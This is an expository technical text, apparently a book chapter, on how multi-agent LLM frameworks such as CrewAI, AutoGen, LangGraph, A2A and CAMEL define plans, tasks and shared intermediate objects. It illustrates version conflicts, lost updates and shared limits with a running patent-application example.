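Chen and colleagues' tests with tools show how the evaluation can catch unfinished work. One task was to find the rules of the 24-point game, an arithmetic puzzle, write a program that solves it, and find similar games. In the first round, the agent responsible for similar games overlooked that part. The evaluator pointed out the omission, and the group corrected it in the next round. The standard single agent failed seven tool tasks, and in six of them it stopped early without meeting every requirement.

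An evaluator can miss a gap, however, or criticize something that is correct. In the mathematics test, mistaken criticism from other agents misled some GPT-3.5 agents, though Chen and colleagues did not see this with GPT-4. The evaluator also responds only after the agents have carried out the whole decision, even if the group went wrong at the start of the round.

### A late discovery in the patent example

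Suppose the agents are writing the application, which is task 4 of the patent plan. The chemist now recognizes the compound in one of the Earlier Patents under an older chemical name. The agents missed this in task 1. The compound is therefore not new, though its medical use may be. The Novelty Memo is wrong and the broad claim to the compound must be removed, but the Evidence Summary is still valid because it depends only on the trials.

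In a fixed sequence, the agents on task 4 cannot return to tasks 1 and 3, and they can output only the Patent Application. They can write the application around a claim they know is invalid, or correct the claims within the application so that it no longer matches the Claims object. A careful agent might add a warning. The user can then correct the Novelty Memo and run the plan again, but a program that can start only from the first task will also repeat task 2, where nothing has changed.

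In a group chat, the chemist can report the discovery at once. The manager broadcasts the message and might select the patent agent, who replaces the broad claim with a narrower one for the medical use. The clinical scientist then confirms that the trials support the new claim, so the team has responded in three turns without restarting.

However, the old claims and the mistaken novelty check are still in the transcript, and nothing marks them as out of date. An agent could copy the wrong version into the application many messages later. The narrower claim also needs its own novelty check, since an earlier patent may cover the same medical use. A second run of the fixed sequence would include that check automatically, but in the chat it happens only if an agent raises it or the manager selects an agent that does.

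A ledger would help with the outdated claims. Magentic-One's Orchestrator could record the earlier patent there as a fact, and the agents would start with cleared contexts after a new plan. But the Orchestrator replans only after repeated stalls, and a team busy writing an application may not look stalled. Until it replans, the Orchestrator would have to notice the conflict and depart from its own plan. *Magentic-UI*'s explicit question about whether to replan suits this situation better.

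### Branches and loops in a graph

A graph is another solution, because the developer can define a path back to an earlier step before the run begins. In Microsoft Agent Framework, the nodes of the graph are called executors. An executor receives a message, does some work and sends a message on. It can be an agent, an ordinary function or a smaller workflow. The edges between executors determine where each message goes.

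Microsoft's *Edges* lists five types of edge. A direct edge leads from one executor to the next, which is enough for a plain sequence. A conditional edge carries a message only if a test succeeds, while a switch-case edge chooses among several destinations. A fan-out edge sends messages to several executors, and a fan-in edge brings messages from several executors to one. In an example from Microsoft's *Understand agent orchestration*, a booking workflow branches when no hotel rooms are available, and a separate executor suggests other dates or places.

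In the patent plan, a fan-out edge could start tasks 1 and 2 together, and a fan-in edge could bring their results to task 3. If the Novelty Memo shows early on that the compound is already known, a conditional edge after task 1 could lead to a step that asks the user whether to continue with the medical use alone. If this is discovered later, another conditional edge could carry the chemist's message from task 4 back to task 1, and tasks 1, 3 and 4 would run again. The developer should limit the number of returns to task 1, since each new draft could prompt another search.

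The loop creates a problem where the branches meet. Task 3 needs both the Novelty Memo and the Evidence Summary, but task 2 doesn't run a second time. In sample code from Microsoft, an executor that joins branches stores each incoming message in a list and proceeds once the list has at least two. After the loop, the list would contain the old memo, the Evidence Summary and the new memo, and the executor would pass on all three. The developer would have to change the code so that the new memo replaces the old one. The same sample includes an executor that proceeds on the first message to arrive. That would suit a plan in which two agents search different databases and a single match is enough to stop work on a claim.

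Some branches also depend on the wording of an agent's message. Microsoft's example for GraphFlow, an experimental graph feature in AutoGen, has a writer, a reviewer and an editor. The draft moves on to the editor if the reviewer's message contains the word "approve", so the message "I cannot approve this" would also send it on. A fixed output format, such as a field that can only be true or false, would prevent this error, though the reviewer could still approve a draft by mistake.

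In GraphFlow, an edge expresses control flow. It determines which agent acts next, while every agent receives every message. In Agent Framework's newer workflows, an edge expresses data flow. It carries the message itself, so an executor receives only what the developer routes to it. Agent Spec, a proposed common format, has a separate type of edge for each. For the patent team, routing would keep the withdrawn claims away from an agent that doesn't need them, whereas a broadcast would send them to every agent.

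An explicit graph also allows checks before any agent starts. According to Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution*, the framework verifies that connected executors use compatible message types, that every executor is reachable from the start of the workflow, and that there are no duplicate edges. These checks would find a task that the developer forgot to connect, but not a plan that connects the wrong tasks.

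The framework then runs the graph in rounds, or "supersteps". In each round, it delivers the waiting messages, runs every executor that received one, and waits for them all to finish before starting the next round. This makes the order of execution predictable and provides a clean point to save progress. A model's output can still vary from run to run, which can change the branch a message takes.

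The wait can also delay work unnecessarily. Suppose a developer splits the novelty check into a quick search and a comparison, while the review of the trials is a single executor that takes an hour. The comparison can't start until the review is finished, even though it doesn't need the review's result. Microsoft suggests merging such a chain into one executor. The comparison could then follow the search without waiting for the review, but the framework could no longer save progress between the two steps.

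### The argument for fixed graphs

*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) classified 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 relied on an agent loop rather than an explicit graph. In an agent loop, one model reads a growing context and chooses each next step. Wei objects to this design on three grounds. The dependencies between steps exist only in the context, where the model may lose track of them. Nothing limits how often the model retries after a failure. And the model can change its plan mid-task without leaving a record of which plan each action followed.

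Wei compares loops and graphs by their "ready set", the steps that could start at a given moment. For a graph with tasks *V* and dependencies *E*, a slightly simplified definition is:

*U* = {*v* ∈ *V* : *v* has not started, and every *u* with an edge (*u*, *v*) ∈ *E* has finished}

In the patent plan, *U* contains tasks 1 and 2 at the start, then task 3, and finally task 4. In a basic agent loop, *U* never contains more than one step, because the model outputs one action at a time. Some loops allow several tool calls at once, but the model's output determines at each step whether this happens. With a graph, the plan itself specifies which tasks can run in parallel, and a person can inspect it.

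LangGraph, which Wei calls the most widely adopted graph-based agent framework, runs independent nodes in parallel. It also has conditional edges, so a model's output can determine which path the work follows. Wei's proposal, Graph Harness, is more restrictive. Its planner, which may be a model, writes a graph without loops, and that version of the plan cannot change while it runs. A separate recovery layer handles failures in a fixed order: it retries the task, then repairs the plan locally, and only then asks for a new plan.

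Wei illustrates the benefit with a ten-step software repair. Agents search two parts of a project, read both, find the cause, try two alternative fixes, run the tests, update the documentation and write a report. An agent loop takes 11 turns, one after another. The graph takes six rounds, because the two searches can run together, as can the two readings, and the documentation update can run alongside the fixes.

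The example is biased toward the graph. Graph Harness is supposed to exclude work in which several branches compete and only one needs to succeed, which Wei illustrates with a pair of alternative fixes. Yet the example runs two alternative fixes at once and continues with the one that succeeds. Also, the loop's first fix fails the tests and the model has to write another, whereas the graph's first fix fails before the tests begin. The example therefore doesn't show what happens in the graph when a fix that seemed to succeed turns out to be wrong.

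The savings also depend on a good plan. If the planner omits a dependency, a task may start without an input it needs, and Graph Harness can catch this only by checking the task's output against a written requirement. If the planner adds a needless dependency, the graph is still valid but runs more slowly. Overhead grows when tasks are too small, and tasks that are too large make it hard to see which work could run in parallel and where an error came from. Wei cites a benchmark in which even GPT-4 was about 15% worse at planning graphs than at planning sequences. Current models are much stronger, but a graph still requires the planner to get more relationships right than a list does.

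Graphs alone don't prevent endless retries either. Wei noticed repeated failure loops in three of the four graph-based projects in the survey and in none of the seven that used state machines, where explicit rules govern each change of state. Wei treats this as a subjective impression, and the sample is very small. The pattern supports the restrictions in Graph Harness more than the use of graphs.

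Those restrictions would be a burden in the patent example. A graph without loops has no edge from task 4 back to task 1, so the late discovery would require a new version of the plan. Before requesting one, the recovery layer would have to retry writing the application and attempt a local repair, although neither can fix a mistaken novelty check. But the user would have a record of both versions and could see which one produced each document.

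Wei has not built or tested Graph Harness and presents its expected gains as predictions. Wei recommends LangGraph for exploratory work whose structure emerges along the way, and sees Graph Harness as a candidate for engineering tasks whose dependencies a planner can state at the start.

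## What a task specifies

A plan sets when each task runs. A complete task specifies five other things: the work, the material to work from, the expected output, the agent responsible, and a test of whether the work is done. AgentCoord's task fields cover the first three and its second stage adds the agents, but it has no field for a test. CrewAI's Task object can specify all five.

### The fields of a CrewAI task

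A CrewAI task can have about twenty fields, but according to CrewAI's *Tasks*, a developer must fill in only the description and the expected output. In one example, the description is to research AI agents thoroughly, and the expected output is a list of ten bullet points. The model receives both as ordinary prose, so the expected output can guide the agent, but CrewAI will still pass a list of nine points to the next task unless the developer adds a check.

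The agent field names a single agent, though that agent may delegate some of the work. If the field is empty, the manager in a hierarchical process chooses an agent. A developer can also give a task its own tools, which override the agent's usual ones.

The context field names the tasks whose outputs the agent receives, replacing the default handover from one task to the next. In a project file, the software rejects any reference to a task further down the list, so two tasks can't wait for each other. If a developer marks a task as asynchronous, the crew starts the next task without waiting for it to finish, but any later task that lists it as context does wait. Tasks 1 and 2 of the patent plan could therefore run at the same time even in CrewAI's sequential process, with task 3 waiting for both.

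For structured output, the developer supplies a schema, usually written with Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against named fields and types. CrewAI's example is a blog post with two text fields, a title and the content. The task description also sets a 200-word limit, but the schema does not include it, so a longer post would still fit the schema.

An agent's answer does not always match the schema. While an agent with tools works, the schema appears only in its prompt. CrewAI checks the final answer against the schema and, if it doesn't fit, calls the model once more with the schema attached to the request and the tools removed. If CrewAI can't convert an answer to the required form, it leaves the structured fields empty and keeps only the raw text.

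In CrewAI, guardrails are the closest thing to a test of whether a task is complete. A guardrail can be a Python function that receives the output and either accepts it or returns an error message. CrewAI sends the message back to the agent, which tries again up to three times by default. If a task has several guardrails, they run in order and each receives the output of the one before, so a guardrail can also tidy the text.

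A developer can instead write a guardrail as a sentence, and the agent's own model then judges whether the output complies. This is practical for tone or style, which are hard to test in code. But the model that made a mistake may also overlook it when checking. One of CrewAI's examples uses a sentence to require fewer than 200 words, although a short function could count them exactly. If neither kind of check is enough, the developer can have a person review the agent's final answer.

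### A patent task in this form

Task 2 of the patent plan, which assesses the compound's medical use, might look like this in CrewAI:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | assess_medical_use |
| Description | Read every trial in the attached file. For each medical use tested, decide whether the trials support it. Count a use as supported only if at least one controlled trial met its main goal. |
| Expected output | One entry per medical use, with the relevant trial numbers, a verdict, and a reason of at most two sentences. |
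| Agent | clinical_scientist |
| Context | Empty |
| Input files | Trial Results |
| Structured output | A list of entries with four fields: use (text), trials (list of numbers), supported (true or false), reason (text) |
| First guardrail (function) | Reject the summary if it omits a trial in the file, and name the missing trial. |
| Second guardrail (sentence) | No reason may claim more than the cited trials measured. |
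| Maximum retries | 3 |

The expected output and the schema organize the summary by medical use, and the description gives a rule for what counts as adequate support. The name "Evidence Summary" specified neither. The context is empty because the clinical scientist doesn't need the Novelty Memo. Otherwise, CrewAI would pass the memo along if task 1 came just before this one.

The first guardrail always gives the same result for the same input, since it only compares two lists of trial numbers. It can't detect a trial that the agent cited but misread. The second guardrail might, if the model notices the mistake on a second look. A wrong verdict can still pass every check, and task 3 would then base claims on it.

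Task 3 is harder to fit into this form. In AgentCoord, it has a team of three and a process of five actions. In CrewAI, a developer who wants to enforce that process would probably create separate tasks for the draft, each of the two reviews and the revision, each with its own agent. The chemist's review is therefore an action in AgentCoord and a task in CrewAI.

An action succeeds when the agent writes its message or the tool returns a result, but a task succeeds only when its output meets the contract. A task can therefore fail even if all its actions succeed. In task 1 of the patent plan, for example, the patent agent might run twenty searches that all return results and still miss the compound because none of them used its older chemical name.

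A task also differs from a plan, although it can contain one. The agent responsible for the novelty check may decide to search by name, then by chemical structure, and then compare the results. Those steps are a plan, but for the rest of the team they are a single task that will produce a Novelty Memo.

### Tasks that are only text

In CAMEL, the task is a piece of text. Li and colleagues expected that a person might have an idea but lack the expertise to turn it into a concrete task, so they added a task specifier, an agent that receives the idea and the two roles and returns a more detailed version within a word limit. In the trading-bot demonstration, the specifier turned the general idea into a bot that monitors social media for positive and negative comments about a stock and trades on the results. The two role-playing agents then worked from this version.

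The specifier is instructed to be creative, so it fills gaps by inventing details. That suited Li and colleagues, who wanted many varied conversations to study, but it is riskier for a user with a particular task in mind. Given only the idea of patenting a new compound, a specifier could settle on a migraine treatment, a use the trials may never have tested. The resulting task would be concrete, but it wouldn't be the one the user intended. It would also be a single passage of text, with no separate field for the expected output or the test of completion.

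In AutoGen's redesigned version, the task is also text. A developer starts a team by passing it a sentence, which becomes the opening message of the conversation. The stopping rule is part of the team. Microsoft's *Termination* lists eleven ready-made conditions, including a maximum number of messages, a time limit, a call to a particular function, and the appearance of a word such as "TERMINATE". Developers can combine them, for example to stop after ten messages or when a critic writes "APPROVE", whichever happens first. In a group chat, the program checks the condition after each agent's response.

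A termination condition determines when the agents stop, whereas an acceptance criterion determines whether their result is good enough. In an example from Microsoft, two GPT-4o agents, a writer and a critic, have to produce a haiku about the weather in Paris, with a limit of three messages. The task, the poem and the critique use up all three, so the run ends before the writer can revise the poem. When the developer continues the run for three more messages, the writer submits a revision, the critic approves it, and the writer thanks the critic. A program that took the last message as the result would therefore return the thanks rather than the haiku.

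The critic's judgment was also wrong. The critic objected that the first line, "Gentle rain whispers", was one syllable short of the required five, but the line has five. The writer replaced it with the critic's suggestion, which also has five, and the critic approved. A condition based on the word "APPROVE" would have stopped this run at the right moment, but the approval rested on a miscount.

In another version of the example, the critic ends the run by calling an approval function that does nothing else. This avoids the false matches that a word like "approve" can cause, but it doesn't make the critic better at counting syllables. AutoGen also returns the reason for stopping along with the transcript, so a program can tell whether the critic approved the result or the run reached its message limit.

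### Tasks with a recorded state

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol, a shared set of formats and rules, that lets agents on different companies' systems delegate work to each other. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 was final by March 2026. As Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026), the agent that requests work (the client) can't see the tools, memory, model or plan of the agent that does it (the server). The client sees a task and the states it passes through, which show how the work is going.

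The client begins by sending a message. The server can answer directly if the request is simple, or it can create a task with a unique identifier. According to the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the other fields of a task are a context identifier that groups related work, the current status, the resulting artifacts, a history of messages, and optional metadata. Artifacts are outputs such as documents, images or structured data. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines nine possible states. One of them means only that the state is unknown, and the others fall into three groups:

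| Group | States | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Submitted, working | Wait, or request cancellation |
| Interrupted | Input required, authentication required | Supply what is missing |
| Terminal | Completed, failed, canceled, rejected | Start a new task |

Suppose the patent team sends its novelty check to a search company's agent. The server creates a task and starts work, then changes the state to "input required" and requests any other names the compound has had. The chemist looks up the older name, the client sends it with the same task identifier, and the search resumes. When the search is finished, the server changes the state to "completed" and attaches the Novelty Memo as an artifact. If the server doesn't cover chemical patents, it can reject the task, which gives the client more information than a general failure would.

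A2A's task object is almost the reverse of CrewAI's. It records what happens to the work but has no field for a description, an expected output or an acceptance test, so the client has to put these in its message. The client can also list the file types it will accept, but that covers only the format. The server decides when to mark a task as completed, so a completed task may not satisfy the client. The A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* leaves it to the client to decide what is acceptable.

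The specification also recommends that servers return results as artifacts rather than messages, partly because a client that loses its connection may miss some messages. The client also wouldn't have to search the conversation for the result.

A finished task can't restart. Ghumare notes that the server returns an error if the client sends the task another message. In an example from *Life of a Task*, a client receives a picture of a sailboat, then requests a red boat in a new message that refers to the first task. The server creates a second task with its own picture. The first task and its picture don't change, so the client can match each result to its request.

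In the patent example, the chemist's late discovery would likewise lead to a second novelty check, and the record of the first would still show what the search company had received and returned. But the protocol doesn't record that the second memo replaces the first, so the client has to keep track of versions.

### Splitting and retrying tasks in Workforce

CAMEL no longer depends on two agents and one specified task. In November 2024, CAMEL-AI's *We have added the Workforce module* (2024) introduced a team with a task planner and a coordinator. CAMEL-AI's *Workforce* describes how the current version handles a large task:

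1. A task agent breaks it into smaller, self-contained subtasks.
2. The coordinator assigns each subtask to the most suitable worker, based on the workers' descriptions and tools.
3. The workers carry out their subtasks, often in parallel.
4. The program stores each result, and subtasks that depend on it can start.

The worker for a subtask can be a single agent or the role-playing pair from CAMEL's original design. The assignment is structured data that pairs a task with a worker and lists the task's dependencies.

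If a subtask fails, the Workforce analyzes the failure and can retry the subtask, replan it, or break it into smaller pieces. For the novelty check, retrying makes sense if the patent database was briefly unavailable, replanning if the search used the wrong terms, and splitting if the search covered too many databases at once. CAMEL-AI sets a default limit of three retries, and developers can switch off individual recovery strategies.

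Workforce also has a pipeline mode with simpler retries. According to CAMEL-AI, a failed task in this mode doesn't stop the work, and the tasks that depend on it receive information about the error. This is reasonable if the later tasks can be done without the missing result. The agents drafting the patent claims could hardly work without a novelty check, though they could at least add a warning.

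All of these measures depend on recognizing a failure. An unavailable database produces an error, but if a search leaves out the compound's older name, the resulting memo looks ordinary, and Workforce would store it and start the next subtask. A guardrail that required a search under every known name could catch the omission, but only if someone had listed the names.

### How finely to divide the work

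A developer could give the whole patent application to one agent as a single task. The agent would have all the material in its context, and could revise the claims if it found a problem while writing the description. But the contract would leave many choices open, such as how broad the claims should be and what to do when the lab work and the trials support different conclusions. A test at the end would also come late, so if a guardrail in CrewAI rejected one claim, the agent would have to retry the entire application.

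Smaller tasks make the contract more precise and allow earlier checks, but they also add handovers. Suppose that each handover has a 98% chance (an invented figure) of preserving a detail, such as an exception to one of the claims, and that no later agent restores it if it is lost. In a chain of four tasks, the chance that the detail survives all three handovers is 0.98³, or about 94%. In a chain of 40 tasks, it is 0.98³⁹, or about 45%. Losses accumulate unless something, such as a good check, recovers the missing details.

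Dividing work can also separate decisions that depend on each other. If one agent writes the broad claim and another writes the narrower ones, both have to choose terms for the parts of the compound, and their claims may not fit together even if each set is sound. The agents in Chacón Sartori's experiment had this problem with lists and dictionaries. A longer description of each task can settle such a choice in advance, but only if the developer has thought of it.

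A travel example in *Life of a Task* has the same weakness. The client first has an agent book a flight to Helsinki. Two more tasks, booking a hotel and a snowmobile trip, depend on the flight and can run in parallel. A fourth adds a spa reservation to the hotel booking. This division works as long as the flight dates suit the other bookings. If the hotel is full on those dates, the client needs a new flight, and an agent may already have booked the snowmobile trip for the wrong day. A single task that compared dates before booking anything would avoid this, but it would be harder to split between agents.

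It is therefore best to divide work where one agent can finish something that others can check and use without reopening the decisions behind it. The review of the trials meets this condition because its verdicts don't depend on how the claims are worded. The broad and narrow claims don't meet it, which is a good reason to have one agent draft them together and let the others comment.

Developers don't have to decide fully in advance how to divide the work. Workforce can start with fairly large subtasks and split one further if it fails, which adds handovers only where the larger subtask proved too difficult. This works better for a search that runs out of time than for a badly drafted claim, which may look finished, so its failure may go unnoticed.

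## How intermediate objects pass between agents

Frameworks usually have a named component for agents and often one for tasks, but many have none for the key objects that connect one task to the next. They can omit it because a model works only from the text in its context. The next agent can continue the work if its context contains the right text, whether that text comes from a titled document or from the last few messages of a chat. Frameworks therefore differ most in how they handle key objects. These differences start to matter when an object changes, or when two agents need to interpret it the same way.

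### Named documents in a shared pool

MetaGPT comes closest to AgentCoord's key objects. Each role must produce particular documents in a set format. For instance, the architect turns the product manager's requirements document into a list of files, the data structures, the interface definitions (the functions that each part of the program offers to the others) and a sequence diagram of the order in which the parts call one another.

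Agents publish these documents to a shared message pool, from which any other agent can retrieve them. Hong and colleagues chose a pool because several roles need the same document, and sending it to each one separately would complicate communication. Architects and engineers, for example, both consult the requirements. Each agent subscribes to messages according to its role so that it doesn't receive irrelevant text. The architect follows the product manager's documents and can largely ignore those of the quality-assurance engineer. An agent waits until it has all the documents it depends on.

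Hong and colleagues print the documents from a demonstration, so a reader can follow the requirements from publication to use:

1. The product manager publishes requirements for a color meter, a program that displays the red, green and blue values of the color under the mouse pointer. The document includes goals, user stories (short statements of what a user wants and why) and a comparison with existing products.
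2. The architect, who follows the requirements, designs a program that captures the pixels on the screen. The design lists four files, including one called color_picker.py.
3. The project manager turns each file into a separate task.
4. The engineer writes color_picker.py. If code fails when it runs, the engineer can go back to the requirements and the design to find the cause.
5. The quality-assurance engineer writes tests for the code.

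### The transcript as the shared object

AutoGen agents pass information through conversation instead of documents. Wu and colleagues explain that each agent builds its context from the messages it has sent and received. Agents in a group chat share one transcript because the manager broadcasts every reply, but an agent in a private exchange has only the messages it sent and received. CAMEL's two role-playing agents also work from their conversation so far.

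A chat transcript at first preserves everything, including details that the designer of a document format might not have expected, such as the chemist's doubts about a claim and the patent agent's reasons for overruling them. But it also mixes drafts, self-criticism, tool results and final answers in the same record. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, point out that a person can often infer which part is the official result, but a program has no reliable way to do so.

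A strong model can also infer the current version if the transcript is complete. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) tested gpt-6-sol on logs of 60 events in which three teams committed, reverted and reapplied changes to a shared setting. With the full log, the model named the current version correctly in all 40 cases. When Heng hid the last event, three versions were equally possible, and the model got only 12 to 17 cases right. This was not significantly better than guessing, even with more reasoning, a second agent as verifier or a vote among five answers. Adding one sentence that named the current version brought the score back to 40.

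Heng also proves the general limit behind this result. Let *C*(*x*) be the set of valid actions in situation *x*, and let *X*(*y*) be all the situations that would look the same to an agent that sees *y*. The agent can always choose a valid action if and only if, for every possible *y*,

⋂ *C*(*x*) over all *x* ∈ *X*(*y*) is not empty.

A method can guarantee success only if all the situations that look alike have at least one valid action in common. If *k* situations look alike and no two of them share a valid action, no method can guarantee a success rate above 1/*k*. Discussion among agents doesn't help unless one of them has seen information that distinguishes the situations.

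A model can miss a decisive message if a program shortens a long transcript to fit the context, or if the message went only to another agent. The model may then fill the gap with an assumption. In a companion test of 80 cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 76 as if the hidden event had changed nothing.

### Task outputs and typed state

CrewAI passes on less, giving the receiving agent only the finished outputs of earlier tasks. The agent doesn't have to work out which draft is final, but it also doesn't see the discussion behind the outputs. If the clinical scientist discounts a trial because its patients were unusual, the patent agent learns this only if the Evidence Summary includes it.

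LangGraph keeps intermediate products in a shared state, a set of named and typed fields that the steps of the graph read and update. For example, a developer could define Claims as text and Objections as a list. If several steps write to the same field, LangChain, the company that develops LangGraph, advises developers to add a "reducer", a function that combines the field's current value with an update. In an example from LangChain, a field contains a list with the word "hi", and a step returns a list with the word "bye". By default, the new list replaces the old one, but a reducer that appends keeps both words.

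Appending suits the patent team's Objections, since a new objection should not erase an earlier one, while replacement suits the Claims because the team needs one current set. An appending field is harder to clear because an empty update leaves the old entries in place. Resolved objections therefore stay there until the code explicitly overwrites them.

### Blackboards and tuple spaces

Shared objects of this kind are much older than language models. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) identifies the first blackboard system as Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program developed between 1971 and 1976. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth et al., 1980) presented it both as a solution to speech understanding and as a general framework for coordinating independent processes. These processes, called "knowledge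 sources", wrote hypotheses on a shared blackboard, for instance that a stretch of sound was a certain word. *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving* (Erman and Lesser, 1975) explains that they could also record which hypotheses supported others, and that the blackboard could hold rival partial solutions at the same time.

*Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of communication between LLM agents, classifies MetaGPT's message pool as a blackboard. In the system described in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), a model selects which agents act next. Agents have no subscriptions, so each selected agent receives the whole blackboard as its prompt and writes its output back. MetaGPT's agents avoid most of this reading by using subscriptions. But Hong and colleagues don't describe links like Hearsay-II's, which would show which requirements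 each part of a design is based on.

Linda, a programming language for concurrent processes, is another precedent. In *Generative Communication in Linda* (Gelernter, 1985), processes communicate through a "tuple space". A tuple is a short ordered record, such as ("Claims", 2, *text*). The operation *out* adds a tuple to the space, which *Linda in Context* (Carriero and Gelernter, 1989) describes as setting the data "adrift". The operation *read* copies a matching tuple and *in* removes one, and both wait if there is no match yet. A tuple can outlast the process that created it, so the sender and receiver need not know about each other or run at the same time.

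MetaGPT's rule about prerequisites works much like Linda's *read*. Linda's *in* operation adds a form of exclusive access, because when two processes request the same tuple, only one gets it. If agents had to take the Claims out of the space before editing them, no two agents could edit them at once.

### What a fixed format preserves

Hong and colleagues argue for structured documents by comparison with the telephone game, in which each player hears only the previous player's version of a message. Agents that relay summaries have the same problem, but agents in a group chat don't, as long as the original message stays in everyone's context. MetaGPT also restates information at each step, turning requirements into a design and the design into tasks and code, but later agents can retrieve the original document from the shared message pool. The document format guarantees that certain fields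 are present, but not that their content is true.

In the color meter demonstration, the user asked for a program to draw images, but the requirements document, though complete, describes a color meter. The architect's design has a field for anything unclear, which contains the sentence "The requirement is clear to me." The engineer's file then opens a dialog for choosing a color, which would suit a drawing program, and the finished application is a drawing program. Hong and colleagues may therefore have combined documents from two runs, so this is weak evidence that MetaGPT misread the request. Either way, a check for missing fields would have accepted the wrong document.

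The tests in the demonstration contain a clearer handover error. The line that should load the color picker is disabled, so the tests as printed can't find the code they are supposed to check. A comment suggests moving that code to a file called color_picker.py. The architect's file list had already put it there, but the agent that wrote the tests didn't use that location.

Two agents can also interpret the same field differently. In an example from Heng, three agents record the length of one beam in meters, millimeters and inches. One converts millimeters to inches by dividing by 25 instead of 25.4. Each conversion looks plausible, but a length of 1 meter comes back as 1.016 meters after passing through all three. A numeric field called "length" would accept all of these values.

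In the patent example, the rule for the Evidence Summary's "supported" field appears only in the clinical scientist's task description. The patent agent receives the summary without this rule and could take "true" to mean that the evidence would satisfy a patent examiner. Defining the field in the summary itself would reduce this risk, but a stricter data type would not.

### Two versions of the claims

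Suppose that, to save time, the user lets the chemist and the clinical scientist edit the claims directly instead of sending critiques to the patent agent. Version 1 claims a family of compounds, a method of making them and their use against two diseases. Both agents open this version. The chemist narrows the first claim to the one compound that the lab work covers, and saves the document. The clinical scientist, still working from version 1, removes a disease that the trials don't support and saves the whole text. Both edits were right, but the second save overwrites the chemist's correction, so the document now lists the right disease but claims the whole family of compounds again.

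The agents who write the application would receive different things under each design:

| Design | What the agents receive |
|---|---|
| Message pool | Two documents of the same kind. The rule about prerequisites checks that the claims have arrived, not which version they are. |
| Transcript | Both versions in order. The later one looks current but lacks the chemist's correction. |
| Task outputs | Two rival outputs if the edits ran at the same time. If they ran in sequence, the second editor would have started from the first editor's version, and the conflict would not have occurred. |
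| Typed state | Only the later version if updates replace the field, or both if they append. |

Database researchers call this a lost update. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reproduced one in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own regression test.

A version number can prevent this. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, a system that keeps a version number for every file. An agent that reads a file receives the current number and must give it when writing. The chemist's save would raise the Claims from version 1 to version 2. The clinical scientist would still give version 1 when saving, so STORM would reject the save and return the current text with the chemist's change marked. The clinical scientist could then remove the disease from that text and save version 3, with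 both corrections. The agent whose save was rejected also gets a short reservation on the file, so two agents can't keep invalidating each other's edits.

A lock, similar to Linda's *in*, would make the clinical scientist wait until the chemist had finished. This avoids wasted edits but can hold up the team, because a model may take minutes to write. Khan compared the costs in 1,800 sessions with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Locking multiplied costs by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude. Checking for conflicts before saving cost about the same as no protection, except on one type of work, where it used roughly 8% more tokens. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a protocol that repairs the conflicting part of an agent's work, so the agent doesn't have to wait or start over.

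### Inputs that change during the work

A version number on the Claims alone would not prevent another failure. Suppose the clinical scientist corrects the Evidence Summary while the patent agent is drafting claims from the old one. Nobody else has changed the Claims, so their version number matches and the save succeeds, but one claim now relies on a withdrawn verdict. *S-Bus* (2026) makes the same objection to ordinary version tags, which cover the item an agent writes but not the other items it has read.

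Khan illustrates the problem with a travel booking. An agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June. The agent books the old date, although no part of the system has malfunctioned. In a pilot with GPT-4o, this error occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions, depending on the type of work. Khan designed the 1% and 100% cases to be extremes, so the results are evidence that the rate depends strongly on the work, but they don't measure how common the error is in practice.

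To prevent errors when agents work at the same time, a system can check whether anything an agent relied on has changed before it writes that agent's update. Heng proves that the result is the same as if the agents had taken turns, provided that every proposed change records all the items it depended on, every write raises the version number of the item it changes, and the check and the write happen in one indivisible step. Khan used proof-checking software to verify programs that detect or prevent such errors. Those proofs assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input, but models in ordinary use don't always do this.

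Heng's first condition is hard to meet with LLM agents. A price that an agent read five turns ago may influence the order it places now, even if the order doesn't mention it. A program can't see which parts of the context influenced the model. It can record everything that entered the context, but it will then reject some changes because of updates to data that didn't influence them.

Heng tested the remedy on simulated customer service for a telephone company by changing a fact after the agent had read it. A safeguard that checked each action against company policy and the current data let the agent act on the old fact in all ten runs, because every action was still allowed. A safeguard that also checked what the agent had read stopped all ten. The benchmark's grader did not penalize the outdated actions, so an agent can score well despite this error.

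In other runs, Heng silently undid a change the agent had made. With the policy check alone, the average score was 0.07 out of 1. It rose to 1.00 when the software monitored completed changes and sent the agent a single notice that one was no longer in effect. Heng inserted all these faults, so the experiment measures how well the safeguards work but does not measure how often they are needed.

### Limits and contradictions that span several agents

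Even when every agent has current inputs, their combined work can break a rule that each agent follows individually. Suppose the application may contain at most 15 claims and already has 11. The chemist and the clinical scientist each add three in separate files. Either addition alone would bring the total to 14, but together they bring it to 17. Heng proves that agents cannot enforce a shared limit if each checks only its own contribution.

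Showing agents the running total does little to keep them within a shared limit. Heng gave teams of a planner, an executor and a verifier a joint limit of 20 commands. All five ordinary teams exceeded it, and so did four of five teams that could see the running count. When the software refused the 21st command, no team went over. Fixed quotas of 14 commands for the executor and 6 for the verifier also worked. A manager agent that only watches the total is therefore not enough. The developer has to give the shared limit an owner that can refuse a change, or divide it into separate limits.

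Contradictions can also escape checks between pairs of agents. Suppose the chemist and the patent agent agree that the compound in the Lab Notebook is the one in the Claims. The patent agent and the clinical scientist agree that the compound in the Claims is the one in the trials. The chemist and the clinical scientist know that the trials used a different salt of the compound. Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three. According to a theorem from database research that Heng applies to agents, pairwise checks are guaranteed to catch every such contradiction only if the overlaps between agents form a tree, with no loops. A team meets this condition if everyone reconciles with one central record.

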